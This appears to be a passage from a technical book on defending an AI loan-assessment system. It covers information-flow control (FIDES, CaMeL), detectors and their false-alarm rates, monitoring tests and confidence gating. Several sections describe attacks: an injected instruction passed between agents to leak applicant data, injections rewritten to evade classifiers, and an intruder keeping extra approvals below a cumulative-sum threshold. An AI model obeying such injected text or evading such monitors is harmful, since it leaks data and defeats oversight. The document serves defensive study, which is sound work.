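Loan officers will want an assistant that can combine documents, so strict separation is not always possible. Information-flow control labels each piece of data and updates the labels whenever data are combined. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that uses this method for language-model agents.

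An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When software derives something new from two sources, it joins their labels, an operation written ⊔:

T ⊔ U = U

{officer, analyst, auditor} ⊔ {officer, auditor, applicant} = {officer, auditor}

A result that combines two sources is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the result. For example, if a letter is untrusted and the applicant may not read the credit file, a summary of both is untrusted and must not go to the applicant.

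Ordinary code checks the labels before each action. A consequential action, such as a payment, goes ahead only if the decision to take it and all its details are trusted. A message goes out only if every recipient is on the list of readers.

Nobody can reliably trace which words in a prompt influenced an answer, so the basic version of this method must assume they all did. Once the assistant's model has read a letter, everything it produces is untrusted, and the check blocks all consequential actions for the rest of the conversation. FIDES avoids this by adding the dual model pattern. It stores untrusted values in variables, which keeps the planning model's context trusted, and uses a quarantined model to answer questions about those values.

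The labels can also record how much information an answer can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so the lender may let it influence an action that free text is not allowed to influence. Like the typed recommendation, this limits how far injected instructions can spread, but they can still distort the answer itself.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat environments, with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. They counted 152 successful attacks against an unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks turned off, and none with the checks on. The checks also stopped every attack on an agent that had labels but no variables. The variables let FIDES complete more tasks with the checks on.

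Two choices make that zero look somewhat better than it is. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a lender won't know in advance which fields attackers will use. They also excluded attacks that only changed some text, without altering the agent's steps or leaking confidential data, though such an attack could distort an assessment.

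### CaMeL and the gap between agents

CaMeL, another system from 2025, combines code-then-execute with labels. The planning model writes a Python program. A special interpreter runs it, tracks where each value came from and can check security policies at every tool call.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with newer models, in teams where a coordinating agent passes subtasks to specialised ones. They adapted AgentDojo to this arrangement and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. They left CaMeL's security policies off and relied only on its fixed program. Protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test cannot show whether CaMeL helps that model. Peters-Gill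 and colleagues caution that this result does not show that GPT-5.5 is immune, since attacks adapted to the target have had some success against every leading model in large-scale tests.

All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration, a user asks the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of all job applicants. The applicant database contains an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent treats the summary as untrusted data, but then pastes it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it sends the summary to both Julie and the attacker. The injected instruction spreads from one agent to the next even though each agent is secure on its own.

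Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by passing untrusted data through a separate channel that keeps the data's labels, and no attack succeeded after that. The lender has a similar gap wherever one model's output becomes part of another model's instructions, as would happen if the loan officer pasted the written explanation from the file into an assistant.

### False claims that break no rule

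A label records where a value came from but not whether it is true. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that exploit this. In one of its 90 cases, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains a claim for $1,074.99 and a false reason for it, for instance that policy requires adding the repair cost or that the system can't process a smaller refund. The agent settles the dispute as asked but refunds the wrong amount.

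Without a defence, such attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time across five models. A defence that restricts which tools the agent may call, and how, only reduced this to 15.4%. Most of the attacks changed the values passed to tools that the task already needed.

Restricting where values may come from can work better. If the refund amount must come from the order record, the figure the buyer gives has no effect. The lender's decision module follows the same rule when it takes income from the account history.

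This requires a trusted record, which some facts don't have. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from misinformation by what the author has authority over. Text is prompt injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its author has no authority to determine. A false statement about something the author has authority over is misinformation, and detecting it usually takes independent evidence. For example, a loan applicant who writes that the lender's debt limit doesn't apply to nurses is attempting prompt injection, while one who says the loan is for a kitchen, when it will pay off gambling debts, is giving misinformation. Isolated calls and labels wouldn't expose the lie about the kitchen, but a builder's estimate might.

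### How much usefulness the restrictions cost

One objection to these patterns is that they make systems too rigid to be useful, and measurements of general-purpose assistants partly support it. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack in Costa and colleagues' tests.

| Environment | No protection | Labels and checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
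| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Workplace chat | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers some of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel. The checks did little harm there because many travel tools may run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaks. GPT-4o also often used the variables incorrectly in travel tasks. In banking, FIDES completed only about half the tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the checks are designed to block. An accounts department that wants an agent to follow the payment instructions in any invoice would face the same conflict, and a better model would not resolve it.

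Better models reduce the losses that come from clumsy planning. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks and found that it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate data channel between agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average.

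*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a less favourable result from tests on newly generated attack cases. CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which tries to find and remove injected text, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, so there may have been only about 40 cases, with one successful attack against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor. Many companies would choose the filter on these figures, but a filter has to recognise each attack, and an adaptive attacker will look for wording that it misses.

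The designs also differ in how many tokens they use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied both to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The FIDES version used almost 30 times as many, because it sent the whole history to the planning model again at every step.

A lender would lose less performance than these figures suggest, because the benchmarks measure how well an agent plans unfamiliar tasks under restrictions, and assessing a loan letter requires no planning. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend building agents for specific applications because they doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent with current models.

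The lender loses any information in the letter that does not fit the fields, such as a fisherman's explanation of why he earns nothing in winter. None of these benchmarks measures that loss. The lender can estimate it by scoring past loans twice, once with the three fields and once with a model that reads the whole letter, and comparing how well each version separates repaid loans from defaults. If the full letter clearly helps, the lender can add a field for seasonal income, or let the model mark a letter as "unusual" and send it to a loan officer.

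## Detecting manipulated cases and attacks in progress

Asking the model for three fields limits what Carl's hidden line can do to his score, but nobody at the lender learns that the line was there. Carl may have lied elsewhere in his application, and other applicants may be using the same trick. A detector can look for signs of manipulation in a single application, in applications and decisions over time, or in the data and model behind the recommendations. An alarm normally puts the case on hold, so false alarms delay honest applicants.

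### How many alarms are right

Suppose a detector catches 90% of manipulated applications and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. In a month with 100 manipulated applications and 9,900 clean ones, it raises 90 true alarms and 198 false ones. Only 31% of the alarms (90 of 288) are correct, and the detector misses ten manipulated applications.

Statisticians call the share of alarms that are right the precision. It depends on the detector's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), and also on π, the manipulated share of all cases:

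precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

In a test set where half the cases are attacks, the same detector has a precision of 98%. If only 10 of the lender's 10,000 applications are manipulated, its precision is about 4%, because it raises nine true alarms and about 200 false ones.

With 100 manipulated applications a month, nine in ten alarms would be right only if the false positive rate were about 0.1%, or ten clean applications a month. Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for systems that detect intruders in computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reported that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false positive rates of around 1% and only rarely reached 0.1%. Adding detectors adds false alarms. If three detectors each flag 2% of clean applications independently, together they flag almost 6%, or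 about 580 a month.

Published test results tend to hide how many false alarms a detector raises when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that search an AI agent's record of tool calls for signs of hijacking. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested themselves had an AUC of 0.879, where guessing scores 0.5. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. Changing only how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks moved its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

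### Checks on a single application

Consistency checks compare the fields of an application with one another and with other records. Dyrmishi and colleagues give examples of rules that a manipulated case can break: a loan should not exceed a certain percentage of income, and income should fit the applicant's employment status and expenses. Ordinary code can test such rules, and a failure is easy to explain to the applicant. But a careful attacker can satisfy all of them. For example, an applicant who moves a card balance to a relative's card for a week submits fields that agree with each other and with the bank's records on that day. The records used for comparison must also be independent of the applicant, so a payslip that the applicant uploads is not enough.

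An outlier score measures how unusual a case is, for instance by its average distance from the ten most similar past applications. It can catch a combination of values that no rule covers, such as a very high income with almost no account activity. It tends to miss cases in which an attacker has changed only a few fields slightly, since these still resemble many legitimate applications. It also flags honest applicants with unusual circumstances, such as a fisherman who earns nothing in winter.

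For letters, the lender could use a classifier trained to recognise injected text. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three publicly downloadable classifiers and a general language model asked to detect injections. He set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless stand-alone prompts, then used the same threshold on emails and tables. Some of these documents ended with an instruction to encode, translate or otherwise change the form of the answer. The last column of the table applies his results to the lender's 100 manipulated and 9,900 clean applications.

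| Detector | Injected instructions missed | Harmless documents flagged | Precision at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.8% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 69% | 14.5% | 2.1% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 97% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Language model as judge | 81% | 0.1% | about 66% |

If 1% of letters are manipulated, a letter flagged by ProtectAI-v2 would be slightly less likely to be manipulated than one drawn at random. The judge has much higher precision, but it catches only a fifth of the attacks, and its false positive rate is based on about one flagged document among 778. Results for loan letters may also differ from those for emails and tables.

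Biswas attributes the misses to the classifiers reacting more to harmful wording than to the presence of an instruction in a document. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded instructions an average attack probability of 0.52 when they stood alone, but only 0.07 inside a document. The classifiers could well miss "Recommend approval" in a loan letter too, since it contains no harmful words. They typically gave the attacks they missed a probability below 1%, so reviewing borderline scores would not have found them. Two small language models followed about four in ten of the injections, and the injections that the larger classifiers missed worked about as often as the ones they caught.

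False alarms can also concentrate on certain people. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested classifiers on harmless public prompts that discuss security. One detector scored above 0.98 on ordinary test data on F1, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, yet it flagged about a third of these harmless prompts. None of the three classifiers that Shire and Kim trained themselves reached an F1 of 0.95 at any threshold that flagged at most 10% of the harmless prompts. Adding harmless but attack-like prompts to the training data almost eliminated errors on similar examples written for the benchmark, but left many on the public ones. The public prompts were deliberately difficult, so a lender would see a lower rate of false alarms. An employer recruiting security staff might not, because honest applicants may well describe prompt injection in their résumés.

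A detector that works on one set of data can also be useless on another. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on part of a benchmark of agent sessions, and it reached an AUC of 0.996 on other sessions from that benchmark. It did no better than chance when they trained it on a different benchmark. A language model that used a published prompt to compare an agent's actions with the user's request needed no training and reached an AUC of 0.930. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 9.6% of the sessions it flagged would have been attacks. A lender should therefore test any detector it buys on its own letters, with invented injections added to some of them.

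### Repeated and near-identical queries

Some attacks can be detected only by comparing many cases. An attacker who can observe only decisions often submits many versions of the same case in succession. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing each user's recent queries and raising an alarm when a new query is unusually close to its nearest neighbors among them. It set the distance threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the ordinary training cases if they arrived in random order.

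An attacker can avoid this by spreading the queries over several accounts. Later systems therefore compare each query with everyone's queries, but this turns up more harmless repeats. Successive frames from a security camera are nearly identical, for example, and so are a couple's separate applications for the same kitchen. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the model's scores to distinguish attacks from harmless repeats. An attacker chooses each new query in response to the previous answer, so the scores follow a pattern over time that harmless repeats lack. In tests on image classifiers, the method detected all the attack sequences with a false positive rate of at most 6%, while an earlier method detected 97% with a false positive rate of 42%.

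Storage limits how far back such a detector can look. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) keeps suspicious histories in memory, moves harmless ones to disk and periodically resets the store. An attacker who leaves long gaps between queries might benefit from the reset.

Lee and colleagues note that attackers who see only a model's decisions can need tens of thousands of similar queries when the inputs are images. Kazoom and colleagues found that attacks on tabular data may need far fewer, and a loan applicant who needs only five attempts leaves little to detect. An attacker can also build a substitute for the lender's model, perfect the application against it offline and submit only the final version, in which case comparing queries reveals nothing. Comparing applications by payout account, telephone number, device and employer is probably more useful to a lender, because these are harder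 to change at every attempt than the stated income.

### A cumulative-sum test for the approval rate

An intruder in the supplier's systems could raise the model's approval rate slightly every day. A limit on the daily rate would have to be generous enough to allow for chance, so it would miss a small rise. The cumulative-sum test adds up small excesses until they become conspicuous:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) reaches h

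Here x(t) is the percentage of day t's applications that the model recommends approving. The lender receives about 500 applications per working day, and the model normally recommends approving 40% of them. The lender sets k at 42, slightly above normal, and h at 8. The sum starts at zero and never falls below it, so a run of days below 42% cannot offset a later rise.

| Day | x(t) | x(t) − k | S(t) |
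|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 43 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 40 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 44 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 45 | +3 | 5 |
| 7 | 43 | +1 | 6 |
| 8 | 46 | +4 | 10 (alarm) |

No single day in this invented series is extreme. With 500 applications a day, chance alone gives the daily rate a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so a daily limit three standard deviations above normal would be 46.6%. The cumulative sum reaches its alarm level on day 8 because there are four high days in a row. Lower values of k and h would catch smaller shifts sooner but cause more false alarms. The lender also needs an equivalent test for falling rates, in case someone makes the model refuse good applicants.

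The test works best against attacks that affect many cases. If a compromised model approved everyone, the sum would pass 8 on the first day. But 100 manipulated applications a month are only five a day. Even if the model approves all five and would otherwise have declined them, the approval rate rises by one percentage point to 41%, which is below k. An intruder who knows k could add about ten approvals a day without making the sum grow on average, although chance would sometimes trigger an alarm. At up to €10,000 each, 200 such loans a month could total €2 million.

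### Telling an attack from a change in the market

If a competitor stops lending and its best customers apply to this lender instead, the approval rate might rise from 40% to 44%. The cumulative sum would then behave as it would under an attack, because the test uses only one number a day and both causes can produce the same numbers.

A change in the market is one kind of drift. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most methods for detecting drift assume it is independent of the model in use. An attacker's changes do depend on the model, and the attacker may also be able to manipulate the drift detector. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes poisoned cases that can arrive during a genuine change and either contradict it, which slows the model's adaptation, or exaggerate it, which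 makes the model adapt too far. An attacker can therefore hide poisoned cases by waiting for a real change in the market.

The lender can narrow down the cause of a rise in approvals by rerunning last month's applications through the model. If the model now approves more of them, the model or its settings have changed. If the results are the same, the applicants have changed, and the lender can look at where the extra approvals come from. A rise confined to one employer or broker is more suspicious than a rise across all regions, though the broker may have opened a new office. Someone has to verify a sample of the applications to find out whether they were manipulated before the repayments come in.

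### Training data, model files and known answers

Other checks look for tampering with the data or the model itself. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, propose digitally signing each training case together with its label. As soon as the lender recorded a loan's outcome, it would sign the application and the outcome together. If an intruder later changed "defaulted" to "repaid", the signature would no longer match.

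The signature doesn't show whether the case was honest. Raff and colleagues note that an attacker can still alter data before it is labelled, or get hired as a labeller, although this affects only new data and the company can return to an earlier version. The fraud ring that repays dozens of small loans doesn't need to do either, because its applications and repayments are real and all the signatures are valid.

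Separate signatures also fail to reveal deletions. An intruder could delete every default by people who named a certain employer and leave only valid records behind. A hash of the whole data set would catch this, because removing even one record changes the hash. Shire and Kim publish such hashes for their benchmark files, so anyone can check that nobody changed the test after the results were known. The lender can do the same for its training data, model file, instructions to the language model and business rules. Like a signature, a hash does not reveal tampering that happened before someone computed it.

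A lender that rents its model has no file to hash, but it can send the same 200 old applications to the supplier every morning and compare the scores with the previous day's. A conventional scoring model should return identical scores. A language model's answers may vary slightly, so the lender has to decide how much variation to allow. This check reveals a replaced model if the replacement scores ordinary applications differently, but it misses a model whose scores change only when an application contains a secret phrase. An intruder who recognises the test applications can return the old answers for them, so the lender should mix them with the day's real applications and regularly replace some of the test set.

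### Random audits with verified answers

A random audit lets the lender estimate how many manipulated applications it missed, which none of these checks can do. The lender picks applications at random, including ones that raised no alarm, and investigates whether each one is genuine. An auditor might phone the employer, obtain account data directly from the bank and compare the letter's extracted text with the visible page. Raff and colleagues recommend such audits whether or not the company fears an attack, because the results give a probabilistic upper limit on the share of attacks.

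If a share p of all applications is manipulated, the probability that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If an audit of 300 applications finds no manipulation, the lender can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires auditing about 3,000 applications and finding no manipulation.

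This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every manipulated application. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the same result puts the limit at about 2%. If the auditor can't recognise a certain trick at all, the result sets no limit on how often that trick is used. Finding three manipulated applications in 300 would suggest a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

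The limit helps the lender decide what protection is worth buying. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one, which resists evasion but is usually less accurate on honest cases. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model makes errors on attacks only at its usual rate. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of cases are attacks and every error costs the same, the robust model is worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, before counting the cost of training it. But an attack can cost more than an ordinary error, because fraudsters do not repay, whereas a lender can often recover part of an ordinary bad loan. If an error on an attack costs ten times as much, the same equation shows that a robust model is worthwhile at an accuracy of about 86%.

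### Attackers who know the detector

A detector's measured success rate is a poor guide to how well it works against an adaptive attacker. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that detection is an easy alternative to robust classification. He considers a detector that either labels a case or rejects it as suspicious. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the original case correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is equally robust at distance ε/2.

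Suppose an attacker has moved a case x to x′, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x′, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches within ε/2 of x′ for any case the detector accepts and uses that case's label. At least one such case exists, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Every case in the search area is at most ε from x, since the two distances add up to no more than ε. By assumption, the detector correctly labels any case it accepts within ε of x, so the label must be right.

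The search is usually far too slow to use, so the proof doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. The proof is mainly useful for testing whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors for altered images and found that the results of 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed at the time. For example, one detector's claimed accuracy of 75% under attack implied a classifier that was equally accurate against changes half as large, but the best real classifier was 30% accurate against changes of that size. The main reason he gives is that most of the evaluations had not used adaptive attacks.

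The theorem requires a measure of distance between cases, which is harder to define for a loan application or a letter than for an image. Unlike an image classifier, a lender can use an independent record such as the account history, which makes it easier both to detect a false income and to score the loan correctly.

The evidence for language models comes from experiments. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Biswas (2026) found that the classifiers missed nearly all injections that had been automatically rewritten as innocent-looking prose. Text addressed to the language model that served as a judge could also influence its verdict. Adding such text raised the judge's miss rate from 71% to 81%, but made two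 of the classifiers catch many more attacks.

Much of the testing in 2026 leaves out adaptive attackers. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included them, and neither their own tests nor those of Shire and Kim did. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a detector that raised F1 by 34.6 points on one set of prompts and false positives by 2.95 points on a set of harmless prompts. It includes a small adaptive test of one component but leaves the full test to a later version. Lee and colleagues did test their method against an attack designed to evade comparisons between queries, and report that the method remained effective. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, includes an adversary that revises failed injections. A lender choosing a detector should ask for results against adaptive attackers and for the false positive rate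 at the same threshold.

### Uses of a detector that attackers can beat

A detector that a determined attacker can evade may still be worth having, because many attackers are not determined, and hidden text copied from a website is easy to detect. Even a skilled attacker has to spend time finding a version that passes. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining the model regularly, for example every quarter, so that an attack perfected on the old version may fail on the new one.

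A detector hinders an attacker more when each failed attempt loses them something they need. If it catches 90% of attempts, independently of one another, an attacker who loses nothing by failing has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts. If every alarm makes the identity and bank account unusable, the attacker needs an average of ten of each per successful loan, and stolen identities with matching accounts cost money and are in limited supply. The lender should therefore limit repeat applications and avoid telling the attacker which detail raised the alarm.

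Detectors also provide evidence after an attack. Abbasi and colleagues treat detection as an audit of finished sessions and count a hijack as detected even though the detector didn't prevent it. Lee and colleagues mention banning the accounts, reporting the case to the authorities and investigating the stored queries. Such follow-up requires records, and Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, describes an injection check that logs the attempt, rejects or cleans the text and alerts the operator. He recommends combining it with an audit trail that records each action, the request that led to it and the reasons for it.

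The lender would therefore add the original letter, the extracted text and all the detectors' scores to the decision module's log. If Carl defaults and an investigator finds the white line in his letter, the lender can search the stored letters for similar wording. It may then find other loans obtained the same way, and perhaps some applications it has not yet paid out.

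## Using confidence to decide when to set a recommendation aside

Every recommendation reaches the lender's decision module with a score, but the rules described so far use only the words "approve", "decline" and "refer". The lender could also use the score to decide which recommendations to act on. A confidence gate accepts a recommendation automatically only if its confidence is above a set threshold. It defers all other cases, passing them to another decision-maker, such as a loan officer or a fixed set of rules.

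### Deriving the threshold from costs

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a classifier that may reject a case instead of labelling it. The rule compares two expected costs. Suppose an error costs the lender €500 on average and a review costs €20, where an error is a recommendation that a full investigation would overturn. If p is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, acting on it costs 500 · p on average. With a reviewer who is always right, deferral is cheaper when

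500 · p > 20, or p > 4%

The gate should therefore accept recommendations with a confidence of at least 96%. Real reviewers make mistakes too. If the loan officer is wrong 2% of the time, a deferred case costs 20 + 0.02 · 500 = €30, and the threshold rises to 6%. More generally, if q is the probability that the reviewer is wrong, the lender should defer when

(p − q) · cost of an error > cost of a review

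If an application is as hard for the officer as for the model, deferring it to the officer wastes money, however low the model's confidence is.

The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule, which is to choose the answer with the smallest expected loss and defer if that loss exceeds the cost of deferring. Suppose approving an unsound application costs €2,000, refusing a sound one costs €200, and a review costs €20 and is always right. The lender should approve automatically only if the probability that the application is unsound is below 1%, and refuse automatically only if it is above 90%. With a single 96% threshold, the lender would approve some applications with up to four times the tolerable risk and send an officer some that it should refuse automatically.

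Choosing the threshold deserves at least as much effort as choosing the model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which combined several models into one credit-risk model, reports that setting the threshold from an explicit cost ratio seemed to matter more than which strong model was chosen.

### Learning which cases to defer

A simple gate treats the reviewer as equally reliable on every case. Learning to defer instead uses past decisions to estimate who is more likely to be right about a given case. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem in 2018 and including human decisions in the loss that the system minimises.

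Suppose the model has a 10% chance of being wrong about each of two applications. The first depends on a salary that the officer can confirm by telephone, so the officer would be wrong only 2% of the time. Deferring it to the officer saves (10% − 2%) · €500 = €40 in errors and costs €20. The second comes from a self-employed applicant whose income the officer can judge only slightly better than the model can, so the officer would be wrong 9% of the time. Deferring it saves only €5 for the same €20. A confidence gate would treat the two applications alike, even though only the first is worth deferring.

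Reviewers also have limited time. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024) applied learning to defer to fraud detection, with different costs for the two kinds of error and a maximum workload for each analyst. Their method estimates each analyst's probability of error from data in which only one analyst has judged each case, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost. It reduced misclassification costs by 8.4% on average, but the nine analysts were synthetic. In *FiFAR*, Alves (2023) explains that no public fraud dataset for this purpose existed and supplies one with 50 simulated analysts. It is unknown whether the saving would be similar with real loan officers.

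### How to measure calibration

These rules need true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off if the estimated probabilities contain errors. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the recommendations with a confidence of 90% should be correct. To turn a credit score of 82 into a confidence, the lender first has to find out how often recommendations with scores around 82 were correct.

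The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The lender sorts past recommendations into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Here is an invented example with 1,000 recommendations.

| Confidence | Recommendations | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% or more | 600 | 97% | 93% |
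| 70% to 95% | 300 | 85% | 80% |
| Below 70% | 100 | 60% | 62% |

ECE = 0.6 · 0.04 + 0.3 · 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.02 = 0.041

Even an average gap of about four percentage points can be costly. A gate at 96% would accept all 600 recommendations in the top row. If the stated confidence were accurate, errors would cost €15 per case, but they actually cost €35. Having an accurate reviewer check each case for €20 would have been cheaper.

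Calibration errors are fairly easy to correct. Platt scaling and temperature scaling use past cases with known answers to fit a simple formula that corrects the model's confidence. These methods keep cases in the same order of confidence, so they can't help if the model's confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 81% of the time and always reports 81% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a gate could only accept all of its answers or none.

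### How much work a gate can automate

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured this difference on 10,705 answers from a small language model, nearly all to reading-comprehension questions. The model got 81% of them right. The table shows the percentage of answers a gate could accept while keeping those answers at a given accuracy. The last column uses six sets of questions not used in training. Alves and Vermeersch chose new thresholds for that column using the same answers they tested them on, so its figures are a best case.

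| Source of the confidence | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 97% accuracy | 95% accuracy, new question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier trained on the model's internal state | 85.5 | 62.1 | 38.2 | 20.7 |
| Random forest trained on the question and answer text | 73.1 | 22.7 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 71.8 | 15.4 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| The same model judging its answer in a second call | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
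| Confidence that the model states with its answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The model's stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, although its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.07, against 0.22 for the classifier on the internal state. The stated confidence took eight different values, most of them near the model's average accuracy. Rescaling cut the classifier's ECE to 0.006. A company that rents its model usually has no access to the internal state, so it would have to use one of the weaker methods.

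With a target of 95% accuracy on accepted answers, the best gate accepted 62.1% of all answers, and the errors it let through made up about 3% of the total. Of the answers left for review, 43% were wrong, so reviewers spent their time where errors were more common. The 95% target is an average over all accepted cases, some of which may have a much higher chance of error, whereas the 4% threshold derived from costs applies to each case separately.

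### How well calibrated language models are

Larger models have the same problem with stated confidence. *Beveridge* (2026), in which developers test their own decision models, reports that five general language models gave their maximum confidence to between 23% and 67% of their answers. Because these answers have the same score, a gate has to accept or defer all of them together. Fewer than 95% of them were correct for each model, so none of the five could automate any decisions at that accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

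Overconfidence lets errors through a gate, while underconfidence sends correct recommendations to review. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models were overconfident on average, particularly on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. When Gemini Flash 2.5 classified business activities from company sustainability reports, its ECE reached 0.684, mostly from overconfidence, according to *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (2025). A study of treatment records, *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), found underconfidence. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.278 and overstated the number of remaining errors. A hospital relying on it to get errors below 5% would have reviewed 84% of patients, 21 percentage points more than necessary.

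Decision models, a newer type of AI model, return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. *General Decision Models* (2026) compared models on 11,257 decisions from ten fields and found the strongest decision models better calibrated than every text-generating model tested, although some of the decision models came from the team that ran the comparison. Rafe and Das (2026) tested several decision models independently in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. The table shows their results for Jev, a commercial decision model, on business workflows, such as deciding whether to pay an invoice, and on sending customer requests to one of 150 handlers.

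| | Business workflows | Customer requests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.2% | 91.3% |
| ECE | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Share accepted with a threshold set for 5% errors | 17% | 93% |
| Actual error rate among those | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Jev was equally well calibrated on both tasks, but a gate could automate most of one and little of the other. Its ECE was 0.251 on a group of social-science tasks, so a lender can't infer calibration on loans from a supplier's figures for other tasks. Computed probabilities are not always more trustworthy than stated ones. Rafe and Das read the probability that the language model Gemma-4-31B assigned to each allowed answer. The top answer had a probability of at least 99.9% in 78% of the workflow decisions, but the model got only 74% of all the workflow decisions right.

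*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested another decision model on the same workflows. The model's average confidence was 21 percentage points below its accuracy, and a single rescaling cut the expected calibration error on new cases from 0.204 to 0.037. However, a selection rule fixed in advance chose a more flexible correction, which overfitted the calibration cases. The gate exceeded its target maximum of 10% errors and accepted some wrong security decisions made with high confidence. Both studies of these workflows used synthetic cases and measured agreement with another language model's labels. In one case, that model had missed a duplicate invoice.

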